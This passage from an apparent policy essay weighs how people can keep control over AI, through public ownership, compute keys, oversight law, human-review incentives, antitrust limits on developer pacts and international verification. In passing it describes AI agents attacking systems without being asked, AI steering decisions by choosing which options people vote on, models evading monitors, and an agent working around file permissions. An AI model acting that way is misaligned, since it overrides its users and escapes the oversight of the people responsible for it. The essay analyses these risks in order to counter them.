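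The tax could severely discourage new investment, because it would apply again whenever a company issued shares. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, sells new shares to raise $10 billion for a data centre. It must also give the fund as many free shares as it sells. If the data centre is worth exactly what it cost, the new investors break even, the fund gains $5 billion and the existing private owners lose $5 billion. Those owners gain only if the data centre is worth more than twice its cost. A company could avoid issuing shares by borrowing or reinvesting its profits, but a developer that loses money can't rely on either for long.

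This would also affect young companies. An investor might put $10 million into a start-up with a 1 in 10 chance of making that stake worth $200 million, an average return of $20 million. If the fund took half of every start-up that passed the $200 million revenue threshold, the average return would fall to $10 million, and the investment would no longer be worth the risk. With a 5 percent levy, the average return would still be $19 million.

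Under the bill, a developer that moved its headquarters abroad but kept mostly the same owners would still count as American, unless it did substantial business in its new country. The law could do much less about an engineer who chose to start a new company in London.

### Who should vote the public's shares?

Politicians might use a fund's votes to reward allies or protect jobs in important districts. Americans debated this risk in the 1930s, when the government was planning a large reserve for Social Security, the public pension system. According to the Hoover essay, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who supported Social Security, feared that investing the reserve in companies would give Washington too much power. Congress allowed the system to hold only government debt. The debate has returned because Trump's purchases of company stakes set a precedent. *Trump turned the government into an investor.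 Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reports that progressives are considering how to use such stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election.

The Hoover essay recommends an independent manager, with Canada's public pension fund as its model. Canada chooses the fund's directors for their professional expertise, and the board, not the government, decides how to invest more than 700 billion Canadian dollars. The national government can't change the fund's rules without broad agreement from the provinces. Norway's fund also has professional managers, but its parliament still argues about which companies the fund should avoid.

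Non-voting shares would be simpler. They pay the same dividends and leave politicians no votes to misuse, but they give the public no more say over AI than a UBI would, and Sanders wants the votes at least as much as the money. An independent manager that cares only about returns has a similar drawback, since it might vote for a release that frightened most of the fund's owners.

With UBC, people could hold the votes themselves, so no government could use them all at once. But small shareholders seldom vote, and organising millions of them is difficult. Trammell and Ho note that a state fund can act for everyone more cheaply. A sensible compromise might be to let the fund vote only on a short list of questions, such as safety testing and access for independent inspectors, and to make it publish every vote, which Sanders's bill already requires.

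The Hoover essay cites polling in which most American workers supported some form of public AI fund or dividend. A question that broad covers everything from a small savings account to half-ownership with board seats, so the result is weak evidence of support for any one of these plans.

### A key instead of a dividend

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes giving each citizen a key to a portion of computing power. Trammell and Ho describe a more drastic arrangement, in which each person owns some valuable equipment and has a "kill switch" that can redirect it, shut it down or destroy it.

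Owning computing power could give citizens leverage that a dividend does not. A shareholder who refuses a dividend does the company no harm. But if companies had to rent computing power from citizens, citizens could hurt them by withholding it, much as workers do when they strike.

Suppose keys control all of a country's computing power, and companies normally use 90 percent of it. If 5 percent of people withdraw their keys, the companies can keep everything running by using their spare capacity. If 30 percent do, only 70 percent of the computing power remains, and the companies must cut their use by more than a fifth. Someone who rents out a key for $300 a month would lose that amount by withdrawing it for a month, which is much less than a month's wages. People without jobs could also take part.

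Most people would probably rent out their keys and forget about them. If a company could lease the keys for twenty years, people would lose their leverage immediately, so the law would have to limit leases to perhaps a month. Hospitals and power grids would need a guaranteed supply of computing power, and every exemption would weaken a strike. Thieves or a hostile state might also steal enough keys to shut down much of the economy. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a badly designed system of kill switches would carry immense risks.

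The keys would also depend on the government that issued them. It could order data centres to bypass the locks or, because AI chips last only a few years, end the system by buying replacements without locks. A citizen's key is therefore less secure than a worker's ability to refuse to work, which doesn't depend on the government installing anything. But everyone could see a government disable millions of keys, while few people might notice if it let a dividend shrink a little each year.

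A country could test the idea in a publicly owned data centre, with monthly leases and no essential services, before it changed any private company's chips. The trial would show how many people ever withdraw a key, and whether anyone can persuade enough of them to withdraw theirs together.

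## Which rules could keep people in charge of decisions?

Shares and computing keys would give people some leverage over AI companies, but not over every lender, hospital or ministry that uses AI. Rules about who makes decisions could cover those organisations too. Such rules are worth having only if they give people more actual control over decisions, so it helps to have a way to measure that control.

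### Counting the groups that can decide

The RAND model focuses on decisive coalitions, the groups able to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if the loss of any member would leave the rest unable to decide. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring which groups are decisive, how large the minimal coalitions are, and how many of their members are people.

The table shows how the ten minimal coalitions on a five-member board that decides by majority change as AI systems take seats:

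| AI members | Coalitions of three people | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of three AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| **4** | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 10 |

On a board of three people and two AI systems, the people can pass a measure without the AI members, but the AI members need at least one person's vote. If a third AI system replaces one of the people, the AI members can pass anything they agree on, and the people can no longer pass anything alone. Control therefore shifts all at once, even though people are replaced one at a time.

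People can also lose control without AI gaining a vote. If two of the five leave and software takes over their work, any two of the remaining three people can decide, so the size of a deciding coalition drops from three to two. In Moon and Boudreaux's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That description also fits five people who must all agree, so it matters who belongs to the coalition.

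### How AI could rule a board of people

AI can also gain control by choosing the options that people vote on, which Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. Suppose a town committee of five people has to save money and could do so in three ways:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two** | Close the pool | Cut bus routes | Raise parking charges |
| **Two** | Cut bus routes | Raise parking charges | Close the pool |
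| **One** | Raise parking charges | Close the pool | Cut bus routes |

When the committee votes on two plans at a time, closing the pool beats cutting bus routes by 3 to 2, cutting bus routes beats raising parking charges by 4 to 1, and raising parking charges beats closing the pool by 3 to 2. An AI system that chooses which two plans the committee votes on can therefore produce any of the three results. For example, if it leaves out parking charges, the committee votes to close the pool. Whichever plan wins, all ten minimal coalitions still consist of people, and the minutes record a free vote.

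Preferences don't usually form a circle like this, but even a plan that would beat both of the others can't win if the AI system leaves it out. "The options the AI excludes are just not there anymore," Boudreaux says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). The system needn't have any aims of its own, since an official could have set it up to favour certain plans.

Counting seats and votes does not measure this kind of control. A town could also record how often members add their own plans and how often those plans win. Giving every member the right to add a plan is easy, but it helps only if they have the time and knowledge to think of alternatives. Boudreaux would track how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one system handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might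 affect human decision-making.

### A person with a stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known law on human oversight, covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess loan or job applicants. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can monitor them, understand their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

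The rules are stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Wrong matches can do some of their worst harm in policing, border control and asylum, but EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for authorities in these areas if they consider it disproportionate.

Organisations that use high-risk systems must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, as *EU AI Act human oversight* explains. But Article 14 doesn't specify how many files an overseer must read or how long to spend on them. The imaginary lender from the discussion of gradual disempowerment might try to comply by assigning one trained officer to its 10,000 applications a year. Competition would push lenders toward the smallest number of officers that regulators accept. *EU AI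 Act human oversight* also warns about systems in which an override needs someone else's approval or leaves no record.

These duties don't apply yet because a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). One reason for the delay was that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines. They published the first standard in October 2026.

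Fear of falling behind competitors also helped delay the high-risk rules before any company had to comply with them. Supporters of the delay spoke of "protecting Europe's competitiveness", according to Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Raposo thinks the rules demand too much and that the delay has only given the EU more time. *The Digital Gorilla* quotes Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who worried instead that the changes would "let loose unsafe AI systems".

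### Why reviewers stop looking

American policy relies on human review too. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is "quickly becoming the default answer" in US plans for government AI, but doubts that it keeps anyone accountable.

There is good reason to doubt rules that rely on people reviewing AI predictions. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. The best arrangement let AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people. Also showing those people the AI's predictions added almost nothing.

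Better AI can make careful review more expensive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose a reviewer earns a fee for each file whose final decision turns out to be right, and careful reading takes effort she values at 2 euros per file. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, she can earn the fee that often by accepting its answers unread. Reading raises her chance by at most 10 percentage points, so the fee has to be at least 20 euros to make reading worthwhile.

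With an error rate of p, the fee must be 2/p. The employer gains from the review only if a mistake costs it more than 2/p²:

| AI error rate | Fee needed per file | Review pays if a mistake costs the employer more than |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | €20 | €200 |
| **1%** | €200 | €20,000 |
| **0.1%** | €2,000 | €2 million |

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes three ways firms might respond: delay adopting better AI, choose less reliable AI that keeps people alert, or drop human review and accept occasional failures. Competition favours dropping review, because the savings are immediate and the failures are rare. Wharton warns that a law requiring human review could create an "illusion of control" if employers don't change how they pay for it.

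The fee rises because the employer pays for correct results. An employer could instead plant a known mistake in one file out of 20 and pay the reviewer 40 euros for each planted mistake she finds. Careful reading would then earn her an average of 2 euros per file, however reliable the AI was. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted mistakes, and the employer would have to remove any they missed. But a regulator could require such tests and compare the results between companies, which it can't do if companies only promise that someone is watching.

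Agents are harder to oversee than systems that make one recommendation at a time, because they can take many steps between checks. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it as it goes. An audit might reveal that an agent paid the wrong supplier, but only someone watching in real time could have stopped the payment.

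### Seats, offices and property for people only

Moon and Boudreaux suggest setting a minimum level of human participation in democratic government, military uses of AI and critical infrastructure. The minimum has to fit the voting rule. On a five-member board that decides by majority, people need three seats to pass decisions without an AI member's vote, but they need four if the board requires four votes.

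A company could get round such a rule by keeping an all-human board but letting AI settle prices, hiring and investments before the board meets. The pressure to let AI decide is strongest in war, where waiting for a person's decision could mean losing. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei argued in February that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. A country could more easily reserve these decisions for people if its rivals did the same, perhaps under an international compact like the one Britain has proposed.

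Governments could also ban AI systems from owning assets or trading for themselves, which *Labor-Replacing AI Could Lead to Human Disempowerment* lists among possible protections. This would address Mowshowitz's fear that AI systems would invest better than people and end up owning nearly everything. The ban would be a small burden on businesses now, since a person or company can own whatever an AI system manages.

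That also makes the ban easy to evade. A trustee who approves every trade an AI system suggests leaves the system in control, although the trustee can still stop using it and a court can hold the trustee responsible. A small state might allow AI-owned companies in order to attract business, as tax havens do, so other countries would have to refuse to recognise those companies for the ban to work. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes that the law treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, states and enterprises, but this doesn't require giving them legal personhood.

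Barring AI from public office would be simple, but AI could still vote on people's behalf. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* imagines a legislature where millions of AI proxies, each trained on one person's views, debate and vote, while people can vote directly on the issues they care about most. By the RAND count, AI systems would cast most of the votes, yet someone who never had time for politics might gain influence. If people stopped checking their proxies, though, they would be like a loan officer who approves loans without reading them. Letting proxies advise people before they cast binding votes would show how often people and their proxies disagree.

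### Paying for mistakes, and hearing appeals

Liability gives an organisation a reason to check its AI even when no law specifies how. The imaginary lender loses 225,000 euros a year by reviewing every application, but the reviews save applicants 750,000 euros. If the lender had to compensate people it wrongly refused, it would break even on the reviews once 30 percent of them won their claims.

Rivals that dropped their officers would face the same claims, so competition wouldn't undermine this rule as easily as it undermines a voluntary review. But applicants would need access to the lender's records to discover and prove that it had wrongly refused them.

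A court also has to decide whether the lender or the AI's maker should pay. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models this choice for users who trust AI too much and a maker that chooses how accurate to make it. Users have little reason to check the AI if the maker pays for everything, but the maker may have less reason to improve accuracy if users pay for everything. The officer who signed the decision should not have to pay, because the lender could then use its staff to avoid liability.

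Liability protects people from bad decisions, but it doesn't necessarily keep people in charge. If AI made fewer mistakes than loan officers, liability would give the lender another reason to replace the officers with AI.

A right to appeal to a person lets applicants challenge decisions themselves, and EU data protection law already provides one for some fully automated decisions. But it corrects few mistakes if few people use it. If one in ten of the lender's 150 wrongly refused applicants appealed, and all won, the lender would correct 15 mistakes. The lender could also save money by making appeals slow, or by giving the person who hears them no time to investigate. Deadlines and published success rates would make this harder.

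*The Digital Gorilla* objects that such rights treat each harm as a separate violation, which makes it hard to challenge how AI shifts power across society. For example, a loan applicant can win her appeal without anyone asking whether one company's model should judge most of the country's borrowers.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly could ask that question. Its organisers choose members of the public by lot to hear experts, discuss the issue and make recommendations. Even a small assembly can represent the public fairly well. If 60 percent of people support a rule, there is about a 98 percent chance that most members of a random group of 99 support it too. Real assemblies are less representative because many people decline the invitation.

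Members of a citizens' assembly don't have to win an election or keep a company ahead of its rivals, so competition puts less pressure on them than on ministers. Competition still affects the government that receives their advice. Ireland held a referendum in 2018 after an assembly recommended changing the law on abortion, and voters approved the change. In France, the government and parliament weakened many of the proposals from a citizens' assembly on climate. An assembly on AI would therefore have more influence if the law guaranteed a parliamentary vote or a referendum on its recommendations.

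AI could control the agenda here too, by writing the briefing papers or summarising the discussion. AI Frontiers describes generative social choice, in which AI systems learn what people want and draft proposals that a large majority would accept. This might find good compromises, but whoever drafts the proposals has the same power over the agenda as the system that prepared the town committee's meeting. Members should be able to write their own proposals and call their own witnesses.

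*AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy relies too heavily on deliberation and selection by lot, and should pay more attention to lasting democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A citizens' assembly disbands after a few months, but unions, parties and campaign groups are still there a year later to check whether the government did what it promised.

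### Microsoft's code

Developers can also train their models to respect human control. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. For example, if an agent preparing a payroll report lacks permission to open one of the files, under the code it should stop and tell the user, even if it could find another way in.

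Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described the company's draft code of conduct for its AI as a constitution of sorts in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The company had not yet used the draft in training. According to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026), Microsoft asked the public for comments and planned to publish a revised version toward the end of the year, to guide models from 2027.

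Competition could weaken or strengthen Microsoft's code. An agent that got into the payroll file would finish more tasks, and some customers would prefer it. Others would pay more for an agent that stays out, especially if they were liable for what it did. But Microsoft can rewrite the code, as Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause. The code also can't settle whose control counts, the lender's or its applicants'.

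### Which decisions should people hand over?

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much people should let AI decide. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). Mills also cited Amodei's remark that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that OpenAI's Sam Altman called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible".

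In reply, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of using phrases like "human control" without changing what they build. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it.

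The leaders' stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. Mills notes that Amodei has also said people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions, and all these companies sell AI that takes over more and more work. The account of opinion inside Anthropic comes from unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how common the view is. Amodei's distinction works well for a single decision but less well for many. Assessing one loan is a task, but a system that assesses every loan in a country helps determine who can buy a home.

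Self-driving cars are a good argument for delegation. Once the statistics show that they are safer than human drivers, insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths. Delegation can also increase agency, for example by letting a blind person travel alone. Boudreaux says his agency has grown in many ways because AI lets him build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make.

Driving is a suitable task to delegate to a machine because the passenger still chooses the destination and anyone can count the crashes. Setting tax rates is less suitable because people disagree about what taxes should achieve, and many want to be able to argue with the people who set the rates and vote them out, even if a machine would choose better.

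### Keeping a way back

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making after delegating it. Boudreaux sees three obstacles. AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly.

Skills may be the first thing people lose. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how ability declines as people delegate more. It assumes that learning requires existing ability and practice, and that people forget what they don't use. With figures for education, medicine, navigation and aviation, the model has a critical threshold beyond which dependence can become irreversible. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines a similar danger to a community's shared knowledge, because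 people who rely on AI may have less reason to learn. Both models are theoretical, so they show how a collapse could happen but aren't evidence that one has begun.

Ordinary staff turnover would be enough to leave the lender short of experienced officers. If it starts with 20, loses 15 percent each year and trains no replacements, it will have about nine after five years and four after ten.

The lender could maintain its staff's skills by having them decide a random 5 percent of applications without first seeing the AI's recommendation. At 30 euros each, 500 applications would cost 15,000 euros a year, compared with 300,000 for reviewing all 10,000. New officers could learn on real cases, and the lender could compare their decisions with the AI's. Boudreaux similarly writes down his own ideas before he asks a model, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him.

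The lender would also need the right to change AI suppliers and a tested plan for working without AI for a few weeks. A law could make the most important delegations to AI expire after, say, three years unless a human panel reviewed the results and renewed them. Competing lenders would still be tempted to skip the practice cases, which bring in no customers, so the rule would have to apply to all of them. But lenders have much less reason to fight a rule that costs 15,000 euros a year than one that costs 300,000.

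## Can rival companies and countries agree on limits?

A national rule requiring human review doesn't put any lender at a disadvantage, because all lenders have to follow it. AI developers that want to slow down have no such rule, and countries have no government above them to make one. Both would have to agree on limits with their rivals and then keep to those limits.

### What makes an agreement last

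An agreement to limit AI development needs four things. Everyone who signs must gain more from it than from racing. They must be able to see whether the others are cheating. Cheating must do the cheater more harm than good. The agreement must also cover anyone who could overtake the signatories while they hold back.

In the earlier dilemma, two developers get 3 each if both test their models and 2 each if both release at once, so they have something to gain from a deal. But either can get 1 more by secretly releasing early. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, and the penalty is F, cheating stops paying when

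p × F > 1

To deter cheating, the penalty must be above 2 if inspectors catch half of all cheats and above 10 if they catch one in ten. A penalty above 10 is more than twice the most a developer can win.

Sometimes nobody can impose a penalty, and the only threat is that the other side will stop cooperating. Suppose the developers face the same choice every six months, and each round matters to them only a fraction d as much as the one before. A cheat gains 1 in every round until its rival finds out. After that both release early for good, and the cheat gets 1 less in every round than it would have by staying honest. If discovery takes T rounds, honesty pays when

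d^T > 1/2

With d at 0.8, the agreement holds if discovery takes three rounds but fails if it takes four. A developer that expects self-improving AI to settle the contest soon cares less about later rounds, which lowers d. With d at 0.4, the agreement fails even if discovery takes only one round. Rivals should therefore find it easier to agree while nobody is close to winning outright.

Limits that cover only some developers are a problem because the leaders are not far ahead. The best open-weight model, which is Chinese, is about three months behind. If the American developers stopped for six months, the Chinese developer could be ahead by the end, although it might also slow down if it learns a lot from American models.

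### Why a pact between companies may be illegal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, common limits among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at a global agreement.

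An agreement between rival companies to limit AI development runs into antitrust law. If two bakers agree to bake less bread, they break the law because scarcer bread costs more. An agreement to improve a product more slowly can harm customers in a similar way, and good intentions may not excuse it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers would be making much the same claim if they defended a pact to limit their work.

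Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported the essay on the day it appeared. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The subscribers object to the companies slowing down together, though they accept that each may do so on its own.

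Public praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of an agreement. The subscribers' claim that delay costs customers something is better supported. If the price of a given AI ability falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a three-month delay would leave customers paying 1.9 times as much as they otherwise would. This figure overstates the cost to the extent that prices fall for reasons other than new models, and it leaves out any harm the delay prevents.

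Amodei had expected legal trouble and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need an exemption or a new law to begin, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Both could be right, because developers can probably share methods for testing models without a waiver, but an agreement on when to train the next model is much riskier legally. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

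In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported antitrust experts' views on whether such cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. A company can already ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a plan, and the department answers in a business review letter. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that keep rivals out. Another wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public themselves. The Chamber, a business lobby, gave neither names nor a count, so its summary is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

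Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is far broader than the waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A freeze would benefit the leader because nobody could catch up.

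Even a generous waiver would only make an agreement legal. It wouldn't punish a company that broke the agreement or bind one that refused to sign.

### A duty instead of a deal

A law that imposes the same limit on every developer avoids the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law hasn't made a deal with its competitors. It also covers companies that would never have signed a voluntary agreement, and courts can enforce it. Even the subscribers who sued don't object to developers asking Congress for regulation.

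Amodei's November essay set out principles for such a law, including risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. The law would spare Anthropic the choice that led it to drop its promise to pause. But it could burden small companies most, as licensing would. President Trump has also rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

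### The fear of a rival state

An American law can't bind a Chinese developer, so many politicians conclude that a country can't risk any limits. They argue that the United States would lose its lead if it stopped while China kept racing, and could increase its lead if it carried on after China stopped. Officials in Beijing can reason the same way. Countries undercut one another on taxes for similar reasons.

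The EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI in the name of competitiveness, out of fear that limits would let rivals pull ahead. But this argument against limits applies to fewer rules than people often claim. Requiring lenders to keep trained loan officers, for example, does almost nothing to slow the training of new models or weaken an army. The argument also assumes that winning is good for the winner. If a rushed AI system might escape control and damage the country that built it, reassuring each government that the other will hold back could be enough for both to accept limits.

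The United States and China agreed on a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026. Former US officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said such talks give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical, though the White House version uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

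An incident channel might stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it sets no limits on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi said that AI must remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's position sounds more favourable to an agreement, but he made no concessions in stating it.

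### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of it. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" there. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

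- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so the compact could cover nearly every frontier developer. Outside checks would make cheating easier to spot. But the proposal so far includes no penalty and no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI, and G20 declarations don't bind their members. The compact would be most useful as a common standard that national laws could enforce. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

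### A treaty that worked and one that failed

Rival states have accepted limits on dangerous technology before. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect the others' explosions from thousands of kilometres away, and none has carried out such a test since. France and China refused to sign and went on testing above ground until 1974 and 1980. The three original signatories moved their tests underground, which the treaty allowed, and the arms race continued.

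In 1972 the same three countries signed a ban on biological weapons, but the ban had no system of inspection. A laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, and Russia admitted this only in 1992.

The two superpowers were about as hostile to each other in both cases, but cheating was much easier to hide in one than in the other. Training an AI model can be easy or hard to hide, depending on how much equipment it takes.

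### Counting computing power

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that training a powerful model takes a great deal of computing power. The EU puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, each a single step of arithmetic, and California's law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶. Computing power is the easiest thing to check because it requires chips, buildings and electricity. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then occupy 30,000 chips for about three months and draw 42 megawatts, which is hard to hide from power companies or satellite imaging.

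A disclosure in early December cast doubt on this approach. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of AI's abilities, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many used far fewer. Anthropic co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish announced this on social media, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

A threshold of 10²⁶ therefore misses some leading models already, and any fixed threshold will miss more each year as algorithms improve. If the operations needed for a given ability halve every eight months, about as fast as Goldstein and Salib say training costs fall, the run in the example would need 3,750 chips and 5 megawatts two years later. A government could lower the threshold by about 65 percent a year to keep up, but it would then have to inspect more and more ordinary companies, universities and data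 centres.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Another participant concludes that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

There are still reasons not to give up on limits based on computing power. As a third participant points out, "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A hidden project with few chips would therefore gain less from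 the leaders' discoveries than the leaders would. Developers also need computing power to find better algorithms, so a limit on a company's total would slow research in a way that a limit on each training run would not.

### What else could inspectors measure?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers often convert it to perplexity:

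perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means that a model's predictions of the next piece of text are as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely options. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would not train models below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of a limit based on loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but raised three objections, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports. Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

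Developers could also make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) remark that a model could surely be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could comply with the limit on loss. They still think a limit would be better than none.

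Kaplan's remaining objection is that if an agreement restricted only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, much as nuclear tests moved underground. He considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce AI that departs from its developers' intentions. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitors, and how much it speeds up AI research.

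Inspectors could also check how a company divides its computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each developer log every job its chips run and let auditors check the records. In their illustration, a company that races uses 66 percent of its computing power to make models more capable, while one that has agreed to slow down uses 20 percent for that and 51 percent to serve customers. They admit that their basic method is too easy to cheat to verify a slowdown, but estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also suggests that companies publish this division, along with how much of their AI research AI does and how well people oversee their AI agents.

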